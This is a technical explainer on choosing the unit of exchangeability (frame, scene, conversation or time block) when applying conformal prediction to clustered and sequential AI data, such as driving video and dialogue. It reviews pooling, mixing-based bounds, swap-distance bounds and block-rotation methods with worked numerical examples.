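# Choosing the unit of exchangeability for sequential and clustered AI data

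## What exchangeability requires and why the unit matters

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error guarantee to the output of any predictive model. These methods replace the model's single answer with a set of answers, such as a range of distances to the car ahead or a short list of labels for an object in an image. The set contains the true answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even for small samples and bad models, though a bad model gets larger sets. It requires the cases that calibrate the method and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means, roughly, that their order carries no information.

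Data from AI systems usually break that assumption if each case is the smallest recorded item. Consecutive video frames show nearly the same street, and the turns of a conversation share a topic, a user and any misunderstanding from earlier turns. The usual fix is to treat a whole group of related items as one case, such as a block of time, a scene, a trip, a conversation or a user. Whatever is treated as one case is the *unit* of exchangeability. This choice determines how many cases the calibration data contain, since 5,000 frames may be only 100 scenes. It also affects what the guarantee means, because a 90% guarantee per frame is quite different from a 90% guarantee per trip.

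### Exchangeability and independence

A list of random items is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering of the list. Independent draws from one distribution have this property, but so do many lists whose items depend on each other. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two binary values that come out as (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and as (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two values leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. The values are not independent, because a 1 follows a 0 three times out of four.

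Pólya's urn, a classical model and an exercise in the same textbook, has dependence in the other direction. The urn starts with one black and one white marble. You repeatedly draw one at random and put it back with another of the same colour, so drawing a colour makes it more likely on the next draw. Yet black-then-white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does white-then-black. The probability of a longer sequence also depends only on how many marbles of each colour are drawn.

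Exchangeability allows dependence, provided the dependence is symmetric, meaning that any two items in the list must be related in the same way as any other two. Video frames violate this condition because two frames half a second apart are near-copies, while two frames from different cities are nearly unrelated. Independence alone does not guarantee exchangeability. If the first half of a list comes from daytime driving and the second half from night driving, the order is informative even if all the items are independent.

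### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, which divides the available data into a part for training the model and a part, the calibration set, for measuring its errors. It works like this:

1. Train the model, and fix a *nonconformity score* s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse the outcome y fits the model's prediction for the input x. For numerical predictions the common choice is the absolute error.
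2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using their known outcomes.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate α and compute the rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The k-th smallest calibration score is the threshold. (If k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible outcome.)
4. For a new input x, return every y whose score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold.

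With n = 100 and α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈90.9⌉ = 91. If the 91st smallest error is 2.3 metres, every later interval extends 2.3 metres on either side of the prediction.

To see why this works, suppose we rank the new case's true score together with the n calibration scores, and there are no ties. If the cases are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the new score is equally likely to have any of the n+1 ranks. It lies at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is k or lower. This has probability k/(n+1), and k was chosen to make that at least 1−α. In the example, the probability is 91/101, or 90.1%. Ties can only raise it. The proof requires the new score to be equally likely to have any rank, but it doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of the score distribution.

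Angelopoulos and colleagues also point out that the calibration cases and the new case have to be exchangeable *given* the training data. With clumped data, this condition can fail if some frames of a scene go into training and others into calibration, because the model then has an advantage on the calibration frames that it will not have on a new scene.

*Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction from controlling how often the prediction set misses the true answer to controlling any loss that shrinks as the set grows, such as the fraction of pedestrians in an image that a detector overlooks. The method picks the smallest threshold at which the average calibration loss, plus a small correction for sample size, is at most α. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on the next case is also at most α.

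### Coverage on average and coverage in one deployment

The probability in that proof averages over both the new case and the draw of the calibration set. This is *marginal coverage*. A team that deploys a system, however, has only one calibration set and therefore one threshold. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe a thought experiment in which the calibration set stays fixed while the system is tested on an endless supply of new cases. The share of cases covered settles at a number that is not exactly 1−α and that would differ with another calibration set. This number is the *calibration-conditional coverage*.

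If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the coverage for a given calibration set follows exactly a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution across calibration sets. Later papers cite *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) for this result. It can be derived by replacing each score with its percentile in the score distribution. These percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the threshold's percentile equals the coverage. Since the threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, its percentile is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which has this Beta distribution. The mean is k/(n+1), which is the marginal coverage.

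Coverage can vary widely around that mean. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 calibration scores and a 90% target, where k = 28. About 15% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%, and about 4% give coverage below 80%, even though the marginal guarantee holds. The standard deviation of coverage is roughly √(α(1−α)/(n+2)). At a 90% target, this is about 3 percentage points for 100 independent scores and 0.4 for 5,000.

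Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their calibration-conditional results for independent, identically distributed data. They warn that exchangeability alone is not enough, because the calibration scores may then not settle around the true quantiles. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Marques F. that partly extends to exchangeable data. If a growing run of test scores is exchangeable with the calibration scores, the long-run share covered still follows a Beta distribution. Frames that cluster by scene satisfy neither condition.

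### Levels of data

Driving data nest in at least four levels. A camera records frames, a stretch of frames makes a scene, several scenes come from one trip, and one car makes many trips. *nuScenes* (2019), a public dataset for autonomous driving, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with images sampled for annotation twice a second, or about 40 per scene. The scenes come from 84 driving logs, about a dozen per log, and the logs come from two cars. Depending on the unit, the sample size is about 40,000 annotated moments, 1,000 scenes, 84 logs, or two cars.

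Using scenes instead of frames as the unit does not guarantee exchangeability with future driving, either. *nuScenes* picked its scenes by hand for being interesting, with dense traffic for example, so a scene from an uneventful commute is not exchangeable with them.

Dialogue systems have a similar hierarchy, in which turns make up a conversation and a user has many conversations. Here too, turns can be dependent even when they come from different conversations. For example, a user who asks every question in legal jargon does so across all their conversations.

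Safety engineers and dataset builders use the word "scene" differently. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a standard on road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, defines a scene as a "snapshot of the environment", including the moving objects and the relationships among everything present. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes, together with the actions and events that connect them and with goals and values. A single frame is therefore roughly a partial record of an ISO scene, and a 20-second clip is closer to a scenario, but dataset papers often call the clip a scene. The *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) uses the word most broadly, for annotated single frames with a little surrounding sensor data, 20-second sequences, and drives of several minutes. From here on, "scene" means a short clip. An *observation* is the smallest recorded item, one frame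 or one turn, and a *group* is a set of observations that may depend on each other, such as the frames of one scene.

### Why a new frame is not one of the old ones

Suppose a calibration set has 100 exchangeable scenes with 50 frames each. If a new frame arrives from a 101st scene, can we add it to the 5,000 calibration frames and apply the rank argument?

Each calibration frame shares its scene with 49 other frames in the list, while the new frame shares its scene with none. If we swap the new frame with, say, frame 17 of scene 3, the last position holds a frame with 49 others from its scene elsewhere in the list, and one of scene 3's positions holds a frame from a different scene. With enough such lists, someone could tell the swapped ones from the originals by the scores alone. The swap therefore changes the joint distribution, so the list is not exchangeable.

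Ramos and colleagues show which step of the proof fails by analysing an idealised model in which every observation in a group has an identical score. With 50 identical scores per scene, the number of calibration frames that score below the new frame must be a multiple of 50 from 0 to 5,000. The new frame then has only 101 possible positions, but the rank argument assumes 5,001 equally likely ones. Real frames are not identical, so the effect is weaker, but the new frame's position still depends mostly on how its scene compares with the other scenes. The proof therefore no longer applies when one pools the frames, although this doesn't prove that coverage collapses. The 5,000 frames may also determine the threshold hardly more precisely than 100 independent scores would.

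Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) make the same point with schoolchildren in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. If a study samples classrooms and then several children from each, children in the same classroom will be more alike than children in different classrooms, so ordinary exchangeability fails. Such data can instead satisfy *hierarchical exchangeability*, which means that the groups are exchangeable with each other and the observations are exchangeable within each group. This is the same as ordinary exchangeability when every group has a single member.

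Unlike schoolchildren, frames come in an order. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between losing exchangeability through grouping and losing it through order. In grouped data the index is only a label, whereas in a time series proximity and direction matter. The paper's example is a temperature forecast whose calibration days all fall in a mild spell and whose test day comes just after a heat spike. A hot day tends to follow a hot day, so the forecast error is likely to be large, and one cannot exchange the test day for a mild one without breaking the sequence. A driving dataset has both problems because its frames are grouped into scenes and ordered in time within each scene. Shuffling the frames of a scene, or picking one at random, removes the order but leaves the grouping.

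### Three things one might want to cover

"90% coverage" is ambiguous for grouped data until one says what the next case is.

The test point might be a new frame from a known scene, as when someone has labelled part of the clip from scene 3 and wants error bounds for the rest. The labelled frames of scene 3 are then the natural comparison, and the other 99 scenes matter less. The task is difficult because the remaining frames may come later and look different. Lee and colleagues set it aside as "a fundamentally different inference problem" from predicting in a new group. It is also rare in deployment, because a vehicle seldom has labelled frames of the street it is driving down.

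More often the next case is one frame from a new scene. The probability then averages over scenes, and over frames too if one picks the frame at random. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022) studies the version with a fixed time step, where each series is a hospital patient. It calls the property cross-sectional validity, meaning that at any given step the intervals cover at least 1−α of patients. It also illustrates that a method can be valid across patients at every step and still never cover some of them.

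Or one might need every frame of a new scene to be covered, because a single missed pedestrian is enough for a collision. A per-frame guarantee barely constrains how often this happens. Suppose coverage is exactly 90% per frame. If a tenth of the scenes fail on every frame and the rest never fail, 90% of scenes have no miss. If misses occur independently across the 50 frames, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of scenes have no miss. If each scene has exactly five missed frames, none do.

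A still stronger guarantee would be coverage at each later step of almost every individual series, given that series' own past. Lin and colleagues prove that, for continuous distributions and without further assumptions, only infinitely wide intervals can guarantee this. Their result does not rule out covering every frame of a new scene with 90% probability, because that probability is an average over scenes, which are exchangeable even though their frames are not.

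## Treating every frame or turn as a unit

The simplest way to calibrate on grouped data is to ignore the groups. In the example with 100 scenes of 50 frames, this means putting all 5,000 scores into one list, taking the score at rank ⌈5,001 × 0.9⌉ = 4,501 as the threshold, and applying it to every later frame. One can pool turns from many conversations the same way. Pooling uses all the data, doesn't require deciding where one scene ends and the next begins, and targets the share of frames covered, which is a quantity many people want.

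The rank argument does not justify pooling, but its conclusion may still be nearly true. This can happen when dependence between frames fades quickly with time, or when the dataset contains so many independent scenes that the dependence averages out.

### Dependence that fades with time

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, prove that ordinary split conformal prediction keeps its guarantee, up to a penalty, for many kinds of dependent data. The algorithm stays exactly the same. They need two conditions, which both concern a threshold that depends on the training data alone:

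- With probability at least 1−δ_cal, the share of calibration scores at or below this threshold is within ε_cal of its true probability.
- The test score falls at or below the threshold with the same probability as the score of a fresh, independent case, to within ε_train.

Coverage is then at least 1 − α − ε_cal − δ_cal − ε_train. The proof uses the true quantile of the scores at level 1 − α − ε_cal. The calibrated threshold is at least this high, except with probability δ_cal, by the condition on the calibration scores. The test score is at or below the quantile with probability at least 1 − α − ε_cal − ε_train, by the condition on the test score. The quantile depends only on the training data, so the argument works even if the test case depends strongly on the calibration cases.

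The penalty is positive even for independent data, where ε_cal = √(log(2/δ_cal)/(2n)). With 5,000 independent scores and δ_cal = 0.01, ε_cal is 2.3 percentage points. Subtracting ε_cal and δ_cal from a 90% target leaves a guarantee of 86.7%. This is a worst-case figure, since the rank argument guarantees the full 90% for the same data.

For dependent data, the penalty depends on how quickly dependence on the past fades. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that can always be told apart. For a time series, the *mixing coefficient* β(a) is the distance between the joint distribution of the past and everything from a steps ahead, and the distribution they would have if they were independent. If the series is stationary (its statistical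 behaviour does not change over time) and β(a) falls fast enough as a grows, the penalty shrinks at the same rate as for independent data. For series that drift, Oliveira and colleagues add a term for the distance between the test case's distribution and that of a randomly chosen calibration case.

Barber and Pananjady's *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) states the order of this penalty more simply. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a matching pair of terms, it is √(τ/n) + β(τ), with the gap τ chosen to make the sum smallest. If dependence vanishes after 50 frames, the penalty for 5,000 frames is of order √(50/5,000) = √(1/100). So even under the theory most favourable to pooling, the precision of the guarantee depends on the number of 50-frame stretches, and is lower than 5,000 independent scores would give.

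Coverage in experiments was much better than such bounds guarantee. Oliveira and colleagues simulated a series in which each value is λ times the previous value plus fresh noise. Three kinds of model predicted the next value from the last 11, with 1,000 values for training and 500 for calibration. Over 10,000 simulations with a 90% target, coverage stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99 and dropped substantially only when λ reached about 0.999. At 0.99, the correlation between two values halves every 69 steps, so the 500 calibration values span several half-lives. At 0.999, halving takes 693 steps, longer than the whole calibration set. Results were similar for a simulated process that switches between two hidden states, where coverage fell below 88% only when the process stayed in the same state at more than 99.9% of steps.

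The real data were minute-by-minute prices for the euro, Brent crude oil and an American stock index in 2021. With a sliding window of 500 calibration minutes, coverage over the year was at least 89.5% for all three. Just after volatile spells, it was between 87.1% and 88.9%, but using 5,000 calibration minutes raised this to between 89.3% and 89.9%.

Pooling probably works better in these simulations than it would on video. The scores need to be nearly independent, and here the scores are prediction errors. If a model has learned the rule of the simulated series, its errors are only the fresh noise, which is independent from step to step however strongly the values depend on each other. But a detector that makes large errors on wet roads at night will make them in most frames of a wet night-time clip.

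The climate experiment by Oliveira and colleagues is a better analogue of video. Each day's temperature map has 7,512 grid points, and neighbouring points resemble each other much as neighbouring frames do. The prediction was the average temperature on that date over the previous 30 years, and the calibration scores were pooled from all the grid points on the same date in earlier years. Average coverage was 90.9%, close to the 90% target. But its standard deviation was 3.3 points across dates and 13 points across locations, so coverage in some places was far from 90%.

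The gap between the calibration data and the test case also matters. Ramos and colleagues analyse a model in which the scores themselves follow the simulated series described above, with 50 calibration scores. If the test score comes one step later, a large λ makes coverage vary more between calibration sets, so more of them give nearly full coverage and more give less than 85%. The direct influence of the last calibration score shrinks roughly as λ to the power of the gap. *Report the Floor* (2026), a paper on baselines for time-series forecasts, describes a different problem with forecasting further ahead. The calibration errors there come from one-step forecasts, and coverage falls when the same interval width is used for longer horizons.

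None of this helps when an effect persists throughout a group. A dirty lens affects every frame of a trip, and a user who writes in legal jargon does so in every turn. Pooling such groups can be justified only by having many of them.

### Many independent scenes

If the scenes are independent and come from one distribution, then for any fixed threshold, each scene's share of frames scoring at or below it is independent of the other scenes' shares. The average of these shares approaches the true probability as the number of scenes grows, so the pooled threshold approaches the correct quantile for an average frame, even if the frames within a scene are near-copies.

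This argument also shows that the condition Oliveira and colleagues place on the calibration scores holds, with the number of scenes in place of the number of frames. For 100 scenes and δ_cal = 0.01, ε_cal is 16.3 points, compared with 2.3 for 5,000 independent frames. The guarantee at a 90% target is then only about 73%, though this is again a worst case.

*The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) proves a sharper result for large samples. It assumes that groups are independent and equal in size, and that the test observation comes from a new group with the same score distribution. As the number of groups grows, the pooled threshold's coverage converges to its target, and its fluctuations become normally distributed. Grouping changes the variance of these fluctuations by a factor called the design effect, but does not change the limit. This is the best argument for pooling available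 to practitioners who treat their data as i.i.d., and unlike the fading argument, it covers persistent scene effects.

The result applies to the average *frame*, so long scenes count for more than short ones. How much this matters depends on whether length and difficulty are correlated. Noonan gives an example from a released dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 reasoning questions, with between 8 and 135 partial solutions per question. One threshold covers 89.1% of the data if every partial solution has equal weight, but 84.1% if every question does. More data would not close that gap, because the two figures are for different populations.

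### The swap-distance bound

Barber, Candès and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach and bound the loss of coverage for any data at all, with no assumption about mixing or groups. Write down the n calibration scores followed by the test score. Make a second list by swapping the test score with calibration score number i, and let d_i be the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. Then

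coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n)/(n+1).

For exchangeable data, every d_i is zero and the usual guarantee holds. The bound can also be small for data that are far from exchangeable, because it involves only one swap at a time. In a noisy time series, a single swap may be almost undetectable even though a full shuffle would be obvious.

Barber and colleagues designed the bound mainly for distributions that drift. They also propose a weighted version of conformal prediction that gives more weight to calibration cases resembling the test case, and the same weights appear in the bound. On Australian electricity data, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed near the target.

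The bound is useless, however, for a persistent scene effect. If all 50 frames of a scene have exactly the same score, the swap of the new frame with frame 17 of scene 3 leaves one odd score in scene 3. The swapped scores can therefore always be told apart from the originals, so the distance is 1. The same is true for all 5,000 calibration frames, so the bound guarantees coverage of at least 0.9 − 5,000/5,001, which is below zero.

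This can happen even when the frames are not identical. Suppose each score is the sum of a scene effect and independent frame noise, both normally distributed, and the scene effect has twice the standard deviation of the noise. We can guess whether the two frames were swapped by comparing each with the average of the other 49 frames in scene 3 and assigning the closer one to that scene. This guess is right about 79% of the time, so the distance is at least 0.58 and the guaranteed coverage is at most 32%. Actual mean coverage for a frame from a new scene is still close to 90% in this model, because there are 100 independent scenes.

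Weighting the frames does not make the bound useful either. Every calibration frame is equally far from the new frame in this sense, so the sum shrinks only if all of them get almost no weight, which makes the prediction interval infinite. Keeping only one frame per scene brings every distance to zero, but that means treating the scene as the unit.

Barber and colleagues say that their bounds are meaningless if the gap is extremely large, and Oliveira and colleagues raise the same problem for time series and spatial data. A meaningless bound leaves open whether coverage is bad, so one has to look at the structure of the data to find out.

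### When all the frames of a scene have the same score

For this idealised model with 100 independent scenes, one can calculate coverage exactly and see when pooling is harmless. Ramos and colleagues prove that the coverage of the pooled threshold has a Beta(r, 101−r) distribution across calibration sets, where r is the pooled rank divided by 50 and rounded up. The pooled threshold is effectively the r-th smallest of the 100 scene scores.

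At α = 0.1 the pooled rank is 4,501, so r = ⌈90.02⌉ = 91. Mean coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%, which meets the target. A rule that used one score per scene would also take rank ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = 91 and get the same threshold, so pooling doesn't change the deployed system in this case.

Counting every frame as a unit makes the calibration appear more precise than it is. The standard deviation of coverage is about 0.030, as it would be with 100 independent scores, instead of the 0.004 expected with 5,000. Roughly one calibration set in 18 gives coverage below 85%, which would practically never happen with 5,000 independent scores. A team that counts frames would therefore report coverage of 90% plus or minus half a point, when the margin should be three points.

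The problem is worse at stricter targets. At α = 0.001, the pooled rank is ⌈5,001 × 0.999⌉ = 4,996 and r = 100, so the threshold is the highest score among the 100 scenes. Mean coverage is 100/101, or 99.0%, so a frame from a new scene is missed about 1% of the time, ten times the nominal rate of 0.1%. Only about 10% of calibration sets reach 99.9% coverage.

The scene-level rule needs rank ⌈101 × 0.999⌉ = 101, but only 100 scores are available, so its threshold is infinite. An infinite threshold is useless for driving a car, but it is correct, because a distribution-free claim of 99.9% needs at least 999 scenes. Pooling hides this shortage by returning a finite threshold.

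In this model, the mean coverage of pooling is never more than 1/101 below its target, for any α. A shortfall of up to one percentage point hardly matters when the allowed error is ten points, but it is most of the risk when the allowed error is a tenth of a point. Real frames differ, so one would usually expect smaller effects, but they are most worth checking for when making a safety claim about rare failures.

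### Practice in computer vision

In *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang and Pavone (2023) use conformal prediction to estimate the position and orientation of objects in a photograph. They acknowledge that exchangeability "typically fails" when the calibration set is a single video, but argue that their test data avoid this problem. The dataset, LineMOD Occlusion, has 1,214 images of eight objects on a table. Its makers divided the hemisphere above the objects into equal pieces and took at most one image from each, so Yang and Pavone conclude that the images are independent.

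Spacing out the views is good practice because it removes near-duplicates, but it does not make the images independent. A regular grid of views is, if anything, the opposite of independent sampling. Random selection would be a better justification. If the calibration images are drawn at random from the 1,214, they are exchangeable with the remaining ones, however the views were laid out. This exchangeability extends only to further views of the same table. For a robot that will see other tables, all 1,214 images form a single group because they show the same table.

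Yang and Pavone calibrated on 200 of the images and tested on all 1,214, including those 200. Coverage was generally within five percentage points of the target, and mostly above it. This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because the calibration images make up a sixth of the test set and, at a 90% target, the threshold covers 90.5% of them by construction. Even with 200 independent calibration images, coverage would have a standard deviation of about two points, so deviations of this size are little evidence for or against dependence.

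In *CHAMP*, Zhang and Carlone (2024) estimate a person's three-dimensional pose from video. Their model takes sequences of 243 frames, about five seconds, and they correctly argue that sequences from different videos depend on each other much less than frames from one video do. This already moves the unit from the frame to a short block. They also cite Yang and Pavone for the idea that evenly spaced cameras make video frames more independent, but this does not follow from the object-pose data, where each view was a separate photograph. In Human3.6M, the main dataset in *CHAMP*, four synchronised cameras film the same movement, which adds dependence.

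Another problem is that the calibration and test sequences show different people. Zhang and Carlone train on five actors and test on two others, and their calibration set is a random 2% of the training data. The model may therefore have been trained on the actor, and possibly the video, in a calibration sequence, but not on the test actors. Coverage was still around 90%, give or take five points, for every activity. Zhang and Carlone call this encouraging, "given the exchangeability assumption is not fully satisfied". The result suggests that pooling worked for these two actors, but a sample of two gives little information about how much coverage varies from person to person.

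### Random re-splits

A common way to defend a calibration is to pool the calibration and test scores, split them again at random many times, and check that average coverage matches the target. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, reports such a check for a system that processes news text in several stages, the first of which finds names of people, places and organisations. Each sentence gets a score based on the word about whose label the model is least confident, and coverage is the share of sentences that score at or below the threshold. Kotte pooled 1,000 calibration and 500 test sentences and re-split them 200 times:

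| Target | Mean over random re-splits | Original test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.906 |
| 0.90 | 0.902 | 0.860 |
| 0.80 | 0.798 | 0.786 |

Comparing the first two columns is a reasonable test for programming errors, but it cannot detect a failure of exchangeability between the original calibration and test sets. Kotte takes the agreement between the columns as confirmation that the implementation is valid. As Noonan points out, however, random assignment alone makes the scores exchangeable. The average over random re-splits would match the target for any 1,500 numbers, whatever the dependence among them.

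Randomly re-splitting the frames can be badly misleading with video. In the earlier example, there were 100 scenes of identical frames, 5,000 frames in all. If we split these frames at random into two halves and calibrate on one half at a 99.9% target, the highest-scoring scene will almost certainly have several frames in the calibration half. The threshold then equals the highest score of all, so the re-split shows 100% coverage, but coverage on new scenes averages 99.0%. The random split puts frames from the same scene in both halves, so it measures coverage on new frames from known scenes.

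A more informative comparison in Kotte's results is between coverage on the original test set and the spread of coverage over the re-splits. At the 95% target, coverage over the re-splits had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and coverage on the original test set was 4.4 points below their mean. A gap of more than three standard deviations would be very unlikely if the original split had been random. At the 80% target, the gap was less than half a standard deviation.

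So the calibration and test sets probably differ in some way, but the gap does not show that grouping was the cause. Grouping could explain the gap, because sentences from one news article resemble each other and the two sets could by chance contain different kinds of articles. But a systematic difference in date or topic would produce the same gap, and so would calibration sentences that are too similar to the model's training sentences.

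Noonan's measurements suggest that grouping by article does not fully explain the gap. Using Kotte's score and model on 14,041 sentences from the same corpus, Noonan compared drawing about 1,000 sentences one by one with drawing them as whole documents. At the 95% level, drawing whole documents raised the variance of coverage by a factor of about 1.6. Inflating the spread of Kotte's re-splits by the same factor still leaves a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. This calculation is rough because Kotte does not report whether the calibration sentences came as whole documents. Noonan does not claim to explain the gap.

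A re-split that keeps each document or scene entirely on one side would be a better check, because it tests the threshold on groups that weren't used to set it. It still wouldn't detect differences between the collected groups and those the system will process in use.

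## Treating blocks of time as units

A camera above a road junction may record for weeks without a natural break, and a team testing a new vehicle may have only one long drive. In both cases there is only one group, so there are no others to average over. If dependence fades with time, though, one can cut the recording into blocks much longer than the time it takes to fade. Frames in the same block can then be near-copies of each other without harm, because the method never reorders them and only the blocks have to be roughly exchangeable.

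### Rotating the recording

*Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) turned this idea into a prediction method with a proven guarantee. Suppose we want to predict the outcomes in the next b time steps. The recording and these steps together make up T steps, or K = T/b blocks.

1. Propose a candidate for the b unknown outcomes and append it to the recording as the last block.
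2. Choose a family of permutations that moves whole blocks. The simplest family rotates the sequence by 0, 1, 2, …, K−1 blocks, and whatever drops off one end returns at the other.
3. Give each rotated sequence a nonconformity score based on the block that is now last, such as the largest prediction error in it.
4. Compute the candidate's p-value, which is the share of the K rotations that score at least as high as the original sequence. The rotation by 0 blocks counts too.
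5. Keep the candidate if its p-value is above α. The prediction set consists of all the candidates kept.

Suppose K = 20 and a candidate implies an error larger than those in 17 of the 19 recorded blocks. Then three of the 20 rotations score at least as high as the original, so the p-value is 0.15 and the candidate stays in a 90% prediction set. Ordinary conformal prediction works the same way but uses all permutations of single observations.

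These blocks do not overlap. The overlapping version rotates the sequence by any number of steps. This gives T rotations, and each window of b consecutive steps comes last in exactly one of them.

### When the guarantee is exact

The set contains the true outcomes with probability at least 1−α if no rotation changes the joint distribution of the sequence. The rotations must also form a group, meaning that applying one after another always gives a rotation in the family. The list of scores is then the same whichever rotation one starts from, so the rank argument works as before.

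Exchangeable data meet this condition, but most time series, even stationary ones, do not, because a rotation joins the end of the recording to its beginning, and those two points were not adjacent in time.

For such series, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove approximate coverage under two conditions. First, the scores of the rotated sequences must have nearly the same distribution as the score of a new block, which holds for stationary series whose dependence fades fast enough. Second, the fitted model's scores must be close to those of an ideal model. A bad model can therefore reduce coverage, which it cannot do when the data are exchangeable.

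The proof includes explicit constants, but they are very loose. Even for independent blocks and a perfect model, it takes around 60 million blocks for the bound on the coverage error to fall below ten percentage points. The theorem gives reason to expect coverage to approach its target as blocks accumulate, but no useful figure for a particular recording.

The fading condition is also hard to check. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, describe a simple series that violates it. Each value is half the sum of the previous value and a coin toss scored as 0 or 1. The correlation between two values halves with each step separating them, yet each value determines all the earlier ones exactly. Using a different measure of dependence, they prove that ordinary split conformal prediction still has approximately the right coverage for this series.

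Chernozhukov and colleagues also simulated a regression with 100 features and autocorrelated errors, using series of 100 or 200 steps and a 90% target. Coverage was very close to 90% for most strengths of dependence and fell somewhat short only for the strongest. Their blocks were one step long, so each observation takes the last position exactly once. Because the fitted model also doesn't depend on the order of the data, the method is the same as ordinary conformal prediction. The result is therefore equally good evidence for treating every observation as a unit and for using blocks.

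### The version with a fixed model

Refitting a neural network for every candidate is impractical, so the split version trains the model once and rotates only the calibration data and the candidate. If the score is the largest error in a block, searching through candidates is also unnecessary. The threshold is the ⌈K(1−α)⌉-th smallest score among the K−1 calibration blocks, and the prediction set extends that far on either side of every prediction in the new block. This is ordinary split conformal prediction with blocks in place of observations.

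*Conformal Prediction Bands for Two-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (Ajroldi, Diquigiovanni and colleagues, 2022) uses the split version to forecast surfaces, such as a daily map of the level of the Black Sea. Each day's score is the largest error on the map, after the error at each place is scaled by how variable that place is, so one band covers the whole sea at once.

They forecast one day at a time, which changes the effect of the blocks. In their worked example, the calibration days are 2, 4 and 5, the test day is 7, and each block has two days. The only rotation that changes the order moves day 4 into last place, so the scores of days 2 and 5 are never used. In general, blocks of length b bring only every b-th calibration score into last place. For one-step forecasts, the split block method therefore amounts to thinning the recording by keeping one score in every b.

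In 1,000 simulations with series of 119 surfaces, coverage was close to the target for blocks of 1, 3 and 6 steps, but longer blocks gave wider bands. Blocks of 6 steps allow only ten rotations, so the threshold for a 90% target is the highest of nine scores. For the Black Sea, Ajroldi and colleagues chose blocks of one day because these gave the narrowest bands, so their main application again uses ordinary split conformal prediction.

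In another comparison, Stocker and colleagues simulated three stationary series with 300 calibration steps and a 90% coverage target. Ordinary split conformal prediction came very close to the target, but the block version, with blocks of two or three steps, fell visibly short on all three series. The theory does not predict this shortfall, since keeping every second or third score still leaves at least 100 of them.

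One possible cause is that the calibration score does not match the claim. For example, a threshold calibrated on the average error in each block is too low for single steps, because averaging removes extremes. With independent, normally distributed errors and blocks of two, this mistake alone would reduce coverage from 90% to about 83%. Whatever the cause here, a threshold calibrated on block scores is valid only for future block scores of the same kind.

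### The smallest possible error rate

The rotation by 0 blocks always counts towards the p-value, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/K. If α is below 1/K, the method keeps every candidate and the prediction set is unbounded. With 1,000 time steps in blocks of 50, K is 20 and no α below 0.05 gives a bounded set. One hour of video at 10 frames a second has 36,000 frames but only 120 blocks of 30 seconds, including the one we want to predict, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.83%. A 99.9% coverage target would require 1,000 such blocks, or more than eight hours of video.

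Results are also imprecise at the minimum number of blocks. With 20 blocks and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of 19 scores. Even if the blocks are independent, about one recording in seven will give coverage below 90%.

Overlapping blocks would allow a p-value of 0.001 with 1,000 rotations, but they do not solve this problem because overlapping does not create more independent blocks. Suppose a candidate has one enormous error and no error at its other 49 steps. That error lies in 50 of the 1,000 windows. With a fixed model and a score such as the largest or the total error, all 50 windows score at least as high as the candidate, so its p-value is at least 0.05. For any α below 0.05, the set therefore still contains candidates with arbitrarily large errors. Overlapping does make the p-values depend less on where the cuts fall.

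### Choosing the block length

Longer blocks reduce the dependence between neighbouring blocks but leave fewer units. The table shows this trade-off for one hour of video, assuming that the correlation between the errors in two frames halves with every 10 seconds between them and that a block's score is its average error.

| Block length | Blocks in one hour | Smallest α with a bounded set | Correlation between neighbouring blocks |
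|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 720 | 0.14% | 0.80 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 0.83% | 0.32 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 3.3% | 0.07 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 8.3% | 0.03 |

No row combines a 1% error rate with nearly independent blocks, so an hour is too short for that claim.

Leaving gaps between blocks can work better than using longer blocks. If a 30-second gap follows every 30-second block, the correlation between neighbouring blocks falls from 0.32 to 0.04, and the hour still contains 60 blocks. Two-minute blocks without gaps are more strongly correlated than these, and the hour contains only 30 of them.

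A recording with a regular cycle may have a natural block length. Prinzhorn, Nijdam and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal time series decomposition with component-wise exchangeability*, propose that in the seasonal part of a series, strong dependence stays within one period, so values from different periods are approximately exchangeable. The block would then be a day for electricity demand, or a full cycle of the traffic lights for the junction camera. This hypothesis covers only regular patterns, not slower changes such as a week of bad weather.

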